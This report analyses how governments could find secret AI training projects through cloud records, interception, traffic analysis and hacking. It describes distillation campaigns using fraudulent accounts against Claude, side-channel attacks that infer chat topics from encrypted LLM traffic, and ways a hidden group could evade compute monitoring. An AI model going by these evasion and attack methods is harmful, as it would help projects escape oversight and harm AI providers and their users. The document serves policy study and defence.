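Keeping the keys elsewhere doesn't fully protect a training run, because ordinary chips can only work on decrypted data. During the run, the data and the model are readable in the machine's memory, and the company that controls the machine might be able to copy them. Confidential computing, which the H100 supports, removes much of this risk. The processor encrypts a customer's memory, or blocks access to it, so that even the cloud company's software can't read it. A careful group could rent chips in this mode and send the keys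 only after checking a cryptographic signature from the hardware that showed the protection was on. The company would still know that the group had run 64 chips for a month.

### Searching for a customer nobody has named

If the agency doesn't have a name to start from, it might want to ask a cloud company for every customer who seems to be training a model in secret. Lawyers call this a reverse search because it uses behaviour to identify people.

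American intelligence law mostly rules out collecting data from these companies without first identifying a target. Section 702 requires a selector for each target. Since 2015, a national security letter has also had to identify a particular person, entity, phone number or account.

Criminal law is less settled. The best-known reverse searches are geofence warrants, which police use to get a company's data on every phone near a crime scene at a certain time. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that these are general warrants, which the Constitution forbids. Another appeals court let prosecutors keep geofence evidence in *Chatrie v. United States*, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear that case. Lawyers planning a reverse search of cloud customers would have to consider these cases first.

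Customers have a weaker privacy claim against a request for chip-rental records than against a geofence warrant, because the records are the cloud company's own business data and don't track anyone's movements. But a geofence warrant begins with a crime, while an agency looking for hidden AI projects would be asking about thousands of customers, hardly any of whom have done anything wrong.

A tax case is a closer precedent. In 2016 the US tax authority demanded records on all American customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, because it suspected that many were not reporting their gains. A judge eventually enforced a much narrower demand, covering about 14,000 customers who had at least $20,000 in one type of transaction in a year. If a law banned unmonitored clusters, officials might get a similar order for everyone who had rented more than 16 chips for over a week. Without such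 a law, they would have no suspected violation to cite.

Cloud companies would also need to know who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who train certain large models. This was still a proposal at the end of 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. That order had set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the start-up's 64 chips would need more than a century to reach. The identity checks would be more useful because they would make it harder to open an account under a false name.

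Finding a suspicious customer also depends on distinguishing training from other work. Cloud companies can measure how busy each chip is, how much memory and power it uses, and how much data it exchanges with other chips. In a typical training run, all the chips work in step for days and pause together to save a copy of the model. Chips that answer users' requests are busier when those users are awake. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released labelled monitoring logs from their own cluster in 2022 and challenged others to identify the jobs from them. But the people who ran those jobs weren't trying to hide. A group that expects monitoring could disrupt this pattern with pauses and dummy work, although that would slow its training.

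Even a classifier that detected model training perfectly would flag every legitimate customer who trains models, so an agency would need some other sign to narrow the list, such as a customer using a false identity or claiming to be doing something else.

### How AI companies detected mass copying

AI companies have already run searches of this kind on their own customers to look for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly distill their own models, but many forbid customers from doing so to build a competitor.

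In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models in this way. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic made a fourth accusation, telling senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports 28.8 million exchanges.

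| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic reported about the activity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; details of the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types; details of the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Timing that matched the company's public product plans; Anthropic noticed while the copying was still going on |
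| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Requests focused on software engineering and on AI that works through tasks by itself |

The individual accounts were not especially busy. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the Alibaba activity to the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June. Spread evenly over 25,000 accounts, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, no more than an enthusiastic programmer might send. Links between accounts revealed the campaigns, along with nearly identical prompts repeated tens of thousands of times on the same narrow skill.

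Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has published only a summary of its evidence, but others have reported similar activity. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that Google documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, and that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made its own accusation in April 2026.

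A September advisory on the copying from the NSA, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and FBI (2026) names the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI. It recommends that AI companies look for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could need. It also urges model companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, because the copying was spread across all of them.

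These were very large efforts by well-known companies. If each of the start-up's twelve members sent its AI assistant 200 requests every working day, they would send about 50,000 a month. DeepSeek's campaign, by far the smallest of the four, equalled only three months of that use. But the start-up's ordinary coding questions would vary from day to day and come from a few honestly registered accounts, so Anthropic would have no reason to flag them. Anthropic's detection methods would become useful if the start-up copied answers in bulk to train its own model, though even then they might miss a few thousand well-chosen examples.

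AI companies also have commercial reasons not to scrutinize their customers too closely. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) says the companies' efforts to detect misuse have had "mixed success" and that the companies must weigh prevention against easy access to their products. An identity check that catches one hidden project may also drive away many paying customers.

An agency that already has the start-up's name is in a much better position, because the AI company only has to find an account rather than recognise the project. An order to the company could produce months of the start-up's questions about its training code.

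### Resellers, split accounts and foreign clouds

A group can make its account hard to find by buying access through someone else. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese customers go through resellers, which NSA, CISA and FBI describe as a grey market of "transfer stations". According to Anthropic, one such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Some services that combine access to many models also automatically remove data about the user.

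If an AI company knows only the reseller, an order naming the start-up would produce nothing. The agency would have to identify the reseller, serve it with a second order, and then match the reseller's customer list to the traffic. This works if the reseller is in the United States and keeps records. If it is in a country that won't cooperate, the agency may be unable to trace the start-up any further. Still, using a reseller hides the customer's name more effectively than the work being done, and Anthropic traced requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek despite the false accounts.

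The start-up can't easily spread a 64-chip training run over eight cloud companies, because the chips need very fast connections between them. Small experiments are easier to split. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, which is a single server. Twelve people could rent eight servers under eight names, and each rental would look like a student project or a small firm trying out an idea. Only someone who compared several companies' records might notice that the logins all came from the same home address.

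Moving to a foreign cloud company with no business in the United States is simpler and more effective, because none of these instruments applies to it. With an order, American authorities could then obtain only old invoices and whatever files the previous cloud company still has.

The Chinese group has been out of reach in this way from the beginning because its cloud company answers to Beijing. But if its members want the best coding assistant, they may buy access to an American model through a transfer station. Their questions would then be on an American company's servers, under someone else's name, and might be the only detailed records of the project outside China.

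## Intercepting communications when most are encrypted

When an agency cannot compel the companies a project uses to hand over data, it can still try to copy the project's communications in transit, from a cable, a radio link or an internet exchange. A small group produces a tiny share of the traffic there, and encryption hides the content of nearly all of it.

### Searching with and without a name

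When an agency collects by selector, its equipment keeps the messages that match and discards the rest, so the collection is small and mostly relevant. But the agency first has to get the selector from somewhere, perhaps from an informant, an allied agency or a conference's list of attendees.

In bulk collection, the agency stores traffic first and searches it later. It might keep everything on a cable, or only the records of which addresses connected and when. An analyst who learns an address today can then look up its activity from last spring, or search for a pattern without knowing any address. American agencies are more restricted in this than British ones, because Executive Order 14086 permits bulk collection for fewer purposes than targeted collection. The order allows bulk collection against terrorism, espionage, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to military and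 other personnel, and transnational crime. A private AI project doesn't clearly fit any of these unless, for instance, it is building a model for hacking.

The Congressional Research Service defines "abouts" collection as acquiring messages that refer to a target but are neither to nor from that target. For example, the NSA could collect an email between two other people if its text contained a targeted researcher's address. The NSA searched for identifiers like that address, not phrases like "training run", so abouts collection was not a way to find unknown groups by the words they used.

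The NSA stopped the practice in 2017. From 2018, the law let the agency resume it only with the FISA Court's approval and, except in emergencies, after congressional committees had 30 days to review the plan. Critics feared that the practice would too easily capture purely domestic messages and those of people not suspected of anything. In 2024, Congress banned the practice under Section 702 without exceptions.

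The ban therefore removed a way to extend a search from a known person to people who mention them. It also prevents the government from using Section 702 to make American companies scan for AI research terms. An agency can still search for words in traffic it collects abroad under Executive Order 12333, and Britain can do so under a bulk warrant. But these searches only work on readable text, and very little text now crosses cables unencrypted.

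### What encryption leaves visible

Most internet traffic uses transport encryption, which protects data between a user and a company's servers. Someone tapping the cable can't read the data, but the company can, and may have to hand it over. End-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading it too. Neither kind hides that a communication took place. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) states that an observer can still see the timing, size, direction and frequency of packets, the small units in which data travels.

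| What remains | What it might reveal about a project | How a careful group can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Which services the members use and, in some records, whom they write to | Relay services that conceal the destination |
| Timing | Working hours, time zone, who replies to whom | Delayed or scheduled sending |
| Volume | The download of a very large model | Carrying files on disks |
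| Location | Phones that gather at one building every day | Leaving phones at home |

What the agency learns about who contacts whom depends heavily on where it intercepts. If two members of the start-up email each other through the same American company, a cable tap shows two people connecting to that company, as millions of others do. Only the company's own records show that one wrote to the other. An observer who watches both connections could try to match when one person sends a message with when the other receives it, but would already need to suspect both of them.

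Relays have a similar weakness. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the final destination from the user's internet provider, but the provider still sees the connection to the VPN, and the VPN company can see where the traffic goes next. Tor, a free network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, does not depend on a single company, but it is too slow for moving large models. Using it can also draw attention where few people do.

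### Following a known researcher's contacts

Contact chaining starts from one person's metadata and works outwards, without needing the content of any messages. Suppose an agency suspects that a researcher who recently left a large AI company has joined a secret five-person group. It lists everyone the researcher communicates with, then everyone those people communicate with, and looks for a cluster of people who write to each other often.

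The list grows quickly. If the researcher has 150 contacts and each of them has 150 others, the second step reaches 22,500 people and the third nearly 3.4 million. Researchers in one field know the same people, so the actual numbers would be lower. This overlap is also a problem, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, and two steps from a well-connected researcher could include a large part of the profession.

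The same arithmetic applied to the NSA's former programme for collecting American phone records. Analysts could trace contacts up to three steps from a suspect until 2014, when President Obama limited them to two. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

Scientists also communicate in ways that resemble a conspiracy. They form small groups, exchange files late at night, work with people in other countries and go quiet before a deadline. Suppose the agency has a test for suspicious contact patterns that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. It would flag about 225 innocent people among 22,500, along with at most the four remaining members of the group.

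Changes in a communication network over time are probably more informative than a single snapshot. Several people who stop writing to former colleagues in the same month and begin communicating mainly with each other are worth a closer look. However, staff at new start-ups that keep commercial secrets behave the same way, and these start-ups greatly outnumber hidden projects.

AI greatly reduces the effort of sorting through such data but doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, considers a spy who leaves a memory card inside a discarded paper cup. A surveillance system could record everyone who drops a cup, but Mulligan doubts that any system could tell the spy from the litterers. But a security service can investigate every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. Contact chaining similarly works reasonably well when the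 agency has independent grounds to suspect the first person and can check a short list by other means, and badly when the starting point is simply "someone who knows about AI".

### Inferring what people ask an AI model

Even an encrypted conversation with an AI model can give away its subject. Most AI services send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. Transport encryption hides the words in each piece but roughly preserves its length:

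size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

The sequence of sizes and pauses therefore depends partly on what the model is writing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use this sequence to recognise a topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers and tested them on versions of the question that were not used in training.

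On a standard measure where 100% is perfect, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations for the same 17 models without any false alarms.

That projection is fragile. For four of the models, the estimated share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the target conversations, and a single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce exactly that fall. A test of this size can't establish that an agency could search millions of conversations without false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the results conservatively, but also note that real eavesdroppers could do better with more data or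 by watching the same user repeatedly.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted interactions with ten models and sorted the requests into six categories, including writing code and mathematical reasoning. Using only the encrypted traffic, their classifiers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six categories. When several AI agents worked on a task together, the classifiers identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy.

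These were favourable conditions. The researchers ran the ten small models themselves, the classifiers chose from a fixed list of possible answers, and the recordings came from the first point on the network, with each interaction separated from the next. An agency at a busy cable would see thousands of users' traffic mixed together. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unauthorised AI agents inside companies, adds that the observer needs a place on the network path and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider. Even then, the observer gets only a probability and does not learn which user was responsible.

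AI companies can also make the method less accurate. McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on models that were especially hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens (words or parts of words) at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending several tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most other models. Adding fake packets doubles or triples the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted the random-text defense. McDonald and Bar Or judge that it probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, although the attack's score remains high.

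In a search for hidden AI projects, the topic matters more than any of these scores. Questions about money laundering stand out from questions about rainbows and coding courses. The start-up's questions about training code look like any other AI engineer's, because a project's secrecy doesn't affect the length of the answers. An agency might learn that an office uses an AI model to write code all day, but many offices do. If the group runs an open-weight model in the same room, there is no traffic to analyse.

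### The traffic of a divided training run

A group with 64 chips has no technical need for more than one site. But it might put 16 chips in each of four places to stay within the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters, hoping that inspectors treat them as separate. The sites would then have to exchange updates over the internet to keep their copies of the model in sync.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, one full update is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. If the sites exchange updates every 10 seconds, each needs an average of 16 gigabits a second, which requires an expensive dedicated connection. But the sites can also train separately and exchange only the accumulated changes. With an exchange every 30 minutes, the average falls to about 89 megabits a second.

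| Interval between exchanges | Average rate in each direction | Data per day in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 16 gigabits a second | 173 terabytes |
| 1 minute | 2.7 gigabits a second | 29 terabytes |
| 30 minutes | 89 megabits a second | 0.96 terabytes |
| All chips in one room | None | None |

The 30-minute rate is comparable to that of several high-quality video streams, and an ordinary business connection can carry it. Storing each parameter's change in one byte would halve the rate again. Less frequent exchange can make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, but a group that cares about secrecy might accept that.

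The content of the updates would be encrypted, so an interceptor would have to recognise the pattern of traffic. Training sites exchange data with the same few addresses day and night, sending about as much as they receive. An off-site backup or a set of security cameras could also produce a steady 89 megabits a second, but mostly in one direction. An internet provider that serves two of the sites could find the pattern fairly easily if it had a reason to look. The group could make the pattern harder to recognise by sending at irregular times.

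### How governments try to regain access

Governments have tried several ways to read encrypted communications. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let government agencies hold copies of the keys, and few people bought it. Britain can jail people for up to two years, or five in a national security case, if they refuse to surrender a password, but demanding the password alerts the suspect to the investigation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to look for child abuse material. On encrypted services, this would probably mean scanning messages on the user's phone before the app encrypts them.

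Agencies have also supplied the encryption themselves. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to foreign governments. From 2018 to 2021 the FBI secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service for criminals, and obtained about 27 million messages. An agency could similarly set up a chip-rental company that promised to ask customers no questions, though it would only catch groups that went looking for such a company.

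The most important current dispute is over a technical capability notice that, according to press reports, Britain's Home Office served on Apple in January 2025. The notice reportedly applied to users worldwide and covered Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts iCloud backups, photos and files. Apple holds no keys to this data, so it could comply only by changing the product. Apple instead stopped offering the setting in Britain in February and challenged the notice.

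In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October, newspapers were reporting a new notice limited to British users' data. In December 2026 the tribunal still had not decided whether the demand was lawful.

Supporters of such notices argue that a judge and a minister must approve each later use, and that no company should be able to put evidence of serious crime permanently out of reach. Apple and most cryptographers reply that an entrance built for one government will also let in thieves and other governments. Evidence for this came in 2024, when American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and reached systems that those companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

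Even if the Home Office won completely, the victory would be of limited use against a careful AI project. A notice binds a company, but anyone can download free encryption software and run it without a company's involvement. The people exposed would mostly be those who rely on a popular service's default settings, as the start-up does and the five Americans may not.

### Weaknesses found by AI

An agency could also defeat encryption by breaking its mathematics, and AI models have begun to make progress on that. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither result affected a system in use.

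A more serious announcement followed on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office revealed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The government has not said which cryptography it means, as Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rely on different mathematics. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They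 plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027.

The timing caused some confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards on 30 November, and that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. According to the joint statement, the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that work.

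*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They also described possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the NSA a first look at important findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. VandeHei adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

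The joint statement does not mention a pause, and the two companies endorse the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA on 8 December disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause.

Someone planning a search should not assume that any agency can now read encrypted traffic, but the news strengthens the case for storing it. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted communications. American agencies can do the same to others. US law generally lets them keep communications collected without a court order for no more than five years, but it makes an exception for encrypted ones.

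Stored traffic could eventually show who belonged to a project and what they built, but it would be much less useful for stopping one, since 64 chips can exceed the draft agreement's limit on post-training in a month or two. Some messages may also stay unreadable. Signal added post-quantum protection in 2023 and Apple's iMessage did so in 2024, so if the companies are right about the new standards, a group that uses up-to-date apps already has a good defence.

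### Interception and the four projects

A cable tap outside the United States would show the start-up's twelve people connecting to an American cloud company, an email service and an AI assistant. With a few weeks of this metadata, an agency could work out their hours, find colleagues it didn't know about and notice large data transfers to rented machines, but it would learn little about what they were building. The same American companies hold readable versions of the communications, so interception is mainly useful here for identifying those companies.

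The Chinese group sends most of its traffic over networks inside China, where foreign agencies have no lawful access and few places to listen. Those agencies may intercept traffic that crosses the border, such as a download from an American model-hosting site or requests to an American AI model through a reseller. China's own authorities have a much easier task because the main Chinese messaging apps do not use end-to-end encryption. The companies that run the apps can read messages and search them for keywords.

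The five Americans send almost nothing that would help an interceptor. Their phones may be the exception, because location records showing all five in the same commercial unit every evening would connect the people to each other and to the building. The phone companies have those records, but since *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018 the police have generally needed a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past locations. If the group divided its chips among four sites, the regular traffic between them would be a second clue, which the group could easily have avoided.

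The state laboratory's computers send nothing over a network, so an agency has to monitor the people around them. The twenty employees have families, phones and travel plans, and someone outside the building orders spare parts and reports to a ministry. Phones that all switch off near the same gate each morning could reveal where the laboratory is. A single badly protected message from a supplier could be more useful than months of encrypted traffic from the ministry. However, the agency would need a copy of the files or a person who has seen them to learn what the model can do.

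## Breaking into networks and reaching computers kept offline

An agency that needs a project's files can try to break into a computer that holds them. An intruder on a researcher's laptop can read a message before the app encrypts it, so end-to-end encryption doesn't protect the message. The laptop may also hold experiment logs that the group never sends to anyone, which record the settings, length and result of each run.

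The most useful evidence is usually small. A log showing that 64 chips trained one model for 45 days might take up a few megabytes, and the code even less. A finished model is much larger. Copying one the size of Kimi K3 over a 100-megabit connection would take about 62 hours, which leaves plenty of time for someone to notice the traffic. An agency that only wants to know whether a group broke a computing limit doesn't need to copy the model.

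### Why hacking suits a known suspect

Breaking in takes separate work for each target, because people use different devices and software. If three operators need two weeks per person, checking the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would take one operator about 625 years, and the hidden project's members might not be among them. British bulk equipment interference lets an agency hack many devices to find one, but someone still has to choose the foreign network.

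In the search for Syria's secret reactor, other intelligence came before the hacking, which is the more usual order. Softpedia's *Computer Trojan Helped Expose Secret Syrian Nuclear Reactor* reports that in 2004 the NSA told Israel about an unusually high number of calls between North Korea's capital and Syria. American officials later became suspicious of a large building under construction in the Syrian desert. Israeli agents then targeted a particular official's computer.

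Accounts differ on how they did it. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, places the operation in Vienna in March 2007, when agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and copied data from a computer there in under an hour. According to The New Republic's *Uncovering Syria's Secret Nuclear Site*, a Syrian official left a laptop in a London hotel room in late 2006, and agents installed a program on it that could steal its data. In both versions, the agents needed physical access to an unattended computer, which held photographs from inside the building.

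The photographs were excellent evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor. The CIA compared them with American satellite images, and other government experts judged them genuine. A CIA team told to challenge the finding concluded, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor." But nobody had found a plant to extract plutonium or any work on a warhead, so the CIA had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme. President Bush decided that this could not justify an attack, but Israel bombed the site that September.

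Similarly, a stolen experiment log could show that a group trained a model above a legal limit, but not what the group meant to do with the model.

### How outsiders have crossed air gaps

Stuxnet was malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, in Iran. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the software in.

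*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) identifies the person who carried Stuxnet into the Iranian plant as an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence, who got in by posing as a mechanic for a front company. The engineer first supplied information that the developers needed to design the attack. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) reports that the newspaper Volkskrant instead named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai, who reportedly installed equipment containing the malware in 2007. The two accounts can't both be right about who carried it in, but both describe a person with a plausible reason to be at the plant. For a later version, the attackers infected five outside companies that they believed had links to the nuclear programme, expecting staff to carry the software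 inside unknowingly on USB drives.

Less famous cases follow the same pattern. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of tools then publicly known for attacking air-gapped networks. All were for espionage, although at least one could also do sabotage, and all used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Most relied on an infected computer outside the isolated network. When an employee plugged a USB drive into that computer and later used the drive inside the network, it carried the malware in and sometimes brought stolen files out. A few tools involved no internet-connected computer, which suggests the attackers had someone on site.

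About half of the tools could only send information out, so their makers had to decide beforehand which files to look for and could not change the instructions later. This is a serious handicap against a research group, whose most important file may have a name that means nothing to an outsider.

Researchers have also shown in laboratories that malware can leak data from an isolated computer through physical side effects, without a drive. ESET found no confirmed use of such a method in a real attack. However, its survey covers only tools that were discovered and made public, several of them after years of use, so it may be missing the most successful ones.

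An air gap doesn't protect disks from physical theft. ProPublica describes how Israeli-trained operatives broke into an unguarded Tehran warehouse in 2018, cut open safes, and took over 1,000 pounds of nuclear records, including computer disks.

### A small group that never connects

Each of these operations depended on a person with access, a supplier, or a drive that moved between computers. Natanz had many such openings because it was a large industrial plant that needed specialised equipment and outside contractors. A group that needs only eight standard servers can buy them once, copy an open-weight model and some training data onto them, and then carry nothing more in or out.

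An agency might tamper with a group's hardware before it arrives. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and altered it. This requires knowing about the purchase before delivery. The agency could instead alter a popular product for every buyer, but that would also affect thousands of innocent customers, any of whom might discover the change.

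The nuclear precedent offers little help. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that the last stages of building a bomb can take place in small laboratories and are hard to observe. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, which needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but a small project can use chips bought before monitoring began.

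If the group isolates its computers completely, its members can't work from home, send a file to an outside expert or download missing software. They must also either leave old flaws in their software or carry in updates on a drive. An ESET researcher warns that an air gap alone won't solve the problems of outdated systems and careless staff. Still, all 17 of the tools ESET studied attacked Windows, while AI servers nearly always run Linux, so the known tools would be more likely to reach the office computers around a training cluster than the cluster itself.

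If the group keeps to its rules, an agency has to recruit a member or enter the building. Mulligan thinks AI researchers may be unusually open to recruitment because many have doubts about their own work. Some may respond less to money or patriotism than to the argument that a particular government would handle AI more safely. That seems plausible for an employee at a large company, but less so for five people who set up a secret project together because they believed in it.

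Mulligan also worries that CIA officers wouldn't recognise valuable information about AI, and proposes basic AI training for all of them. For example, an officer abroad might hear from a state laboratory's electrician about eight new servers behind a locked door and not report it.

### How AI changes hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it can find and exploit software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected partners and over 40 other organisations for defensive work. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps.

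Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a weakness in software from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the weakness to gain control. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is three to 13 months, so it is clearer that the model is ahead of the trend than by how much.

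The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks much of the practical gain is in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

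Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* relays a report that the agency is using Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work at the NSA to adapt the model, and that the agency could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. It isn't clear whether those engineers take part in operations.

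AI could make hacking more useful for finding suspects by reducing the work involved. If it cut the work in the earlier example to a tenth, about 60 operators could check 5,000 people in a year. That would be feasible, but it would be a huge intrusion on people who have mostly done nothing wrong. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people still have to direct AI models and check their results, so the saving may be smaller.

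The same models help defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects shows how far repairs lagged behind by late May:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
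| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because the 90 days usually allowed for fixing a flaw before its details are published had barely begun. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix. For now, this delay favours intruders who can find and use a flaw within days. Defenders could gain in the longer run, as widely used software has fewer flaws worth finding.

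A few agencies also won't keep the attackers' advantage to themselves for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that they can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. A hidden project can run an open-weight model on site to check its code, but smaller states and criminals can use the same model to break into other projects.

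None of this lets a model cross an air gap. The Next Web (2026) relays an account of a test in which Mythos got into classified American systems "not in weeks, but in hours", though people dispute what the result means. The testers presumably already had some connection to those systems. If the account is accurate, it suggests that defenders of an isolated network have little time to respond once someone gets inside, which is a good reason for a project to guard its disks carefully.

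### Legal routes for hacking

American agencies can hack foreigners' computers abroad under Executive Order 12333 without a court order. American computer-crime law exempts properly authorised intelligence and police work, but the host country's law doesn't.

Damaging a computer requires more authority than copying from it, so an American intelligence agency with authority to read the state laboratory's files cannot corrupt its training run on that authority alone. For an agency to sabotage a project covertly, the president must generally sign a written finding and inform the congressional intelligence committees.

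Inside the United States, the FBI can hack a computer under a criminal search warrant. A judge can normally approve searches only in the judge's own district. Since December 2016, a judge has also been able to approve a remote search elsewhere if someone has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. Both cases still require probable cause of a crime. To hack a computer for intelligence purposes, the FBI would need a FISA order, which requires the target to be a foreign power or its agent.

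Courts have let the FBI act on computers whose owners were not suspects. The newsletter cogdef reports that Russian military intelligence hijacked about 18,000 home routers worldwide to steal passwords, and that the FBI disrupted the campaign in 2026 with court authorisation. The FBI was responding to a known crime, and it would have a much weaker case for entering thousands of computers to see whether any belonged to an AI project.

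### What can go wrong

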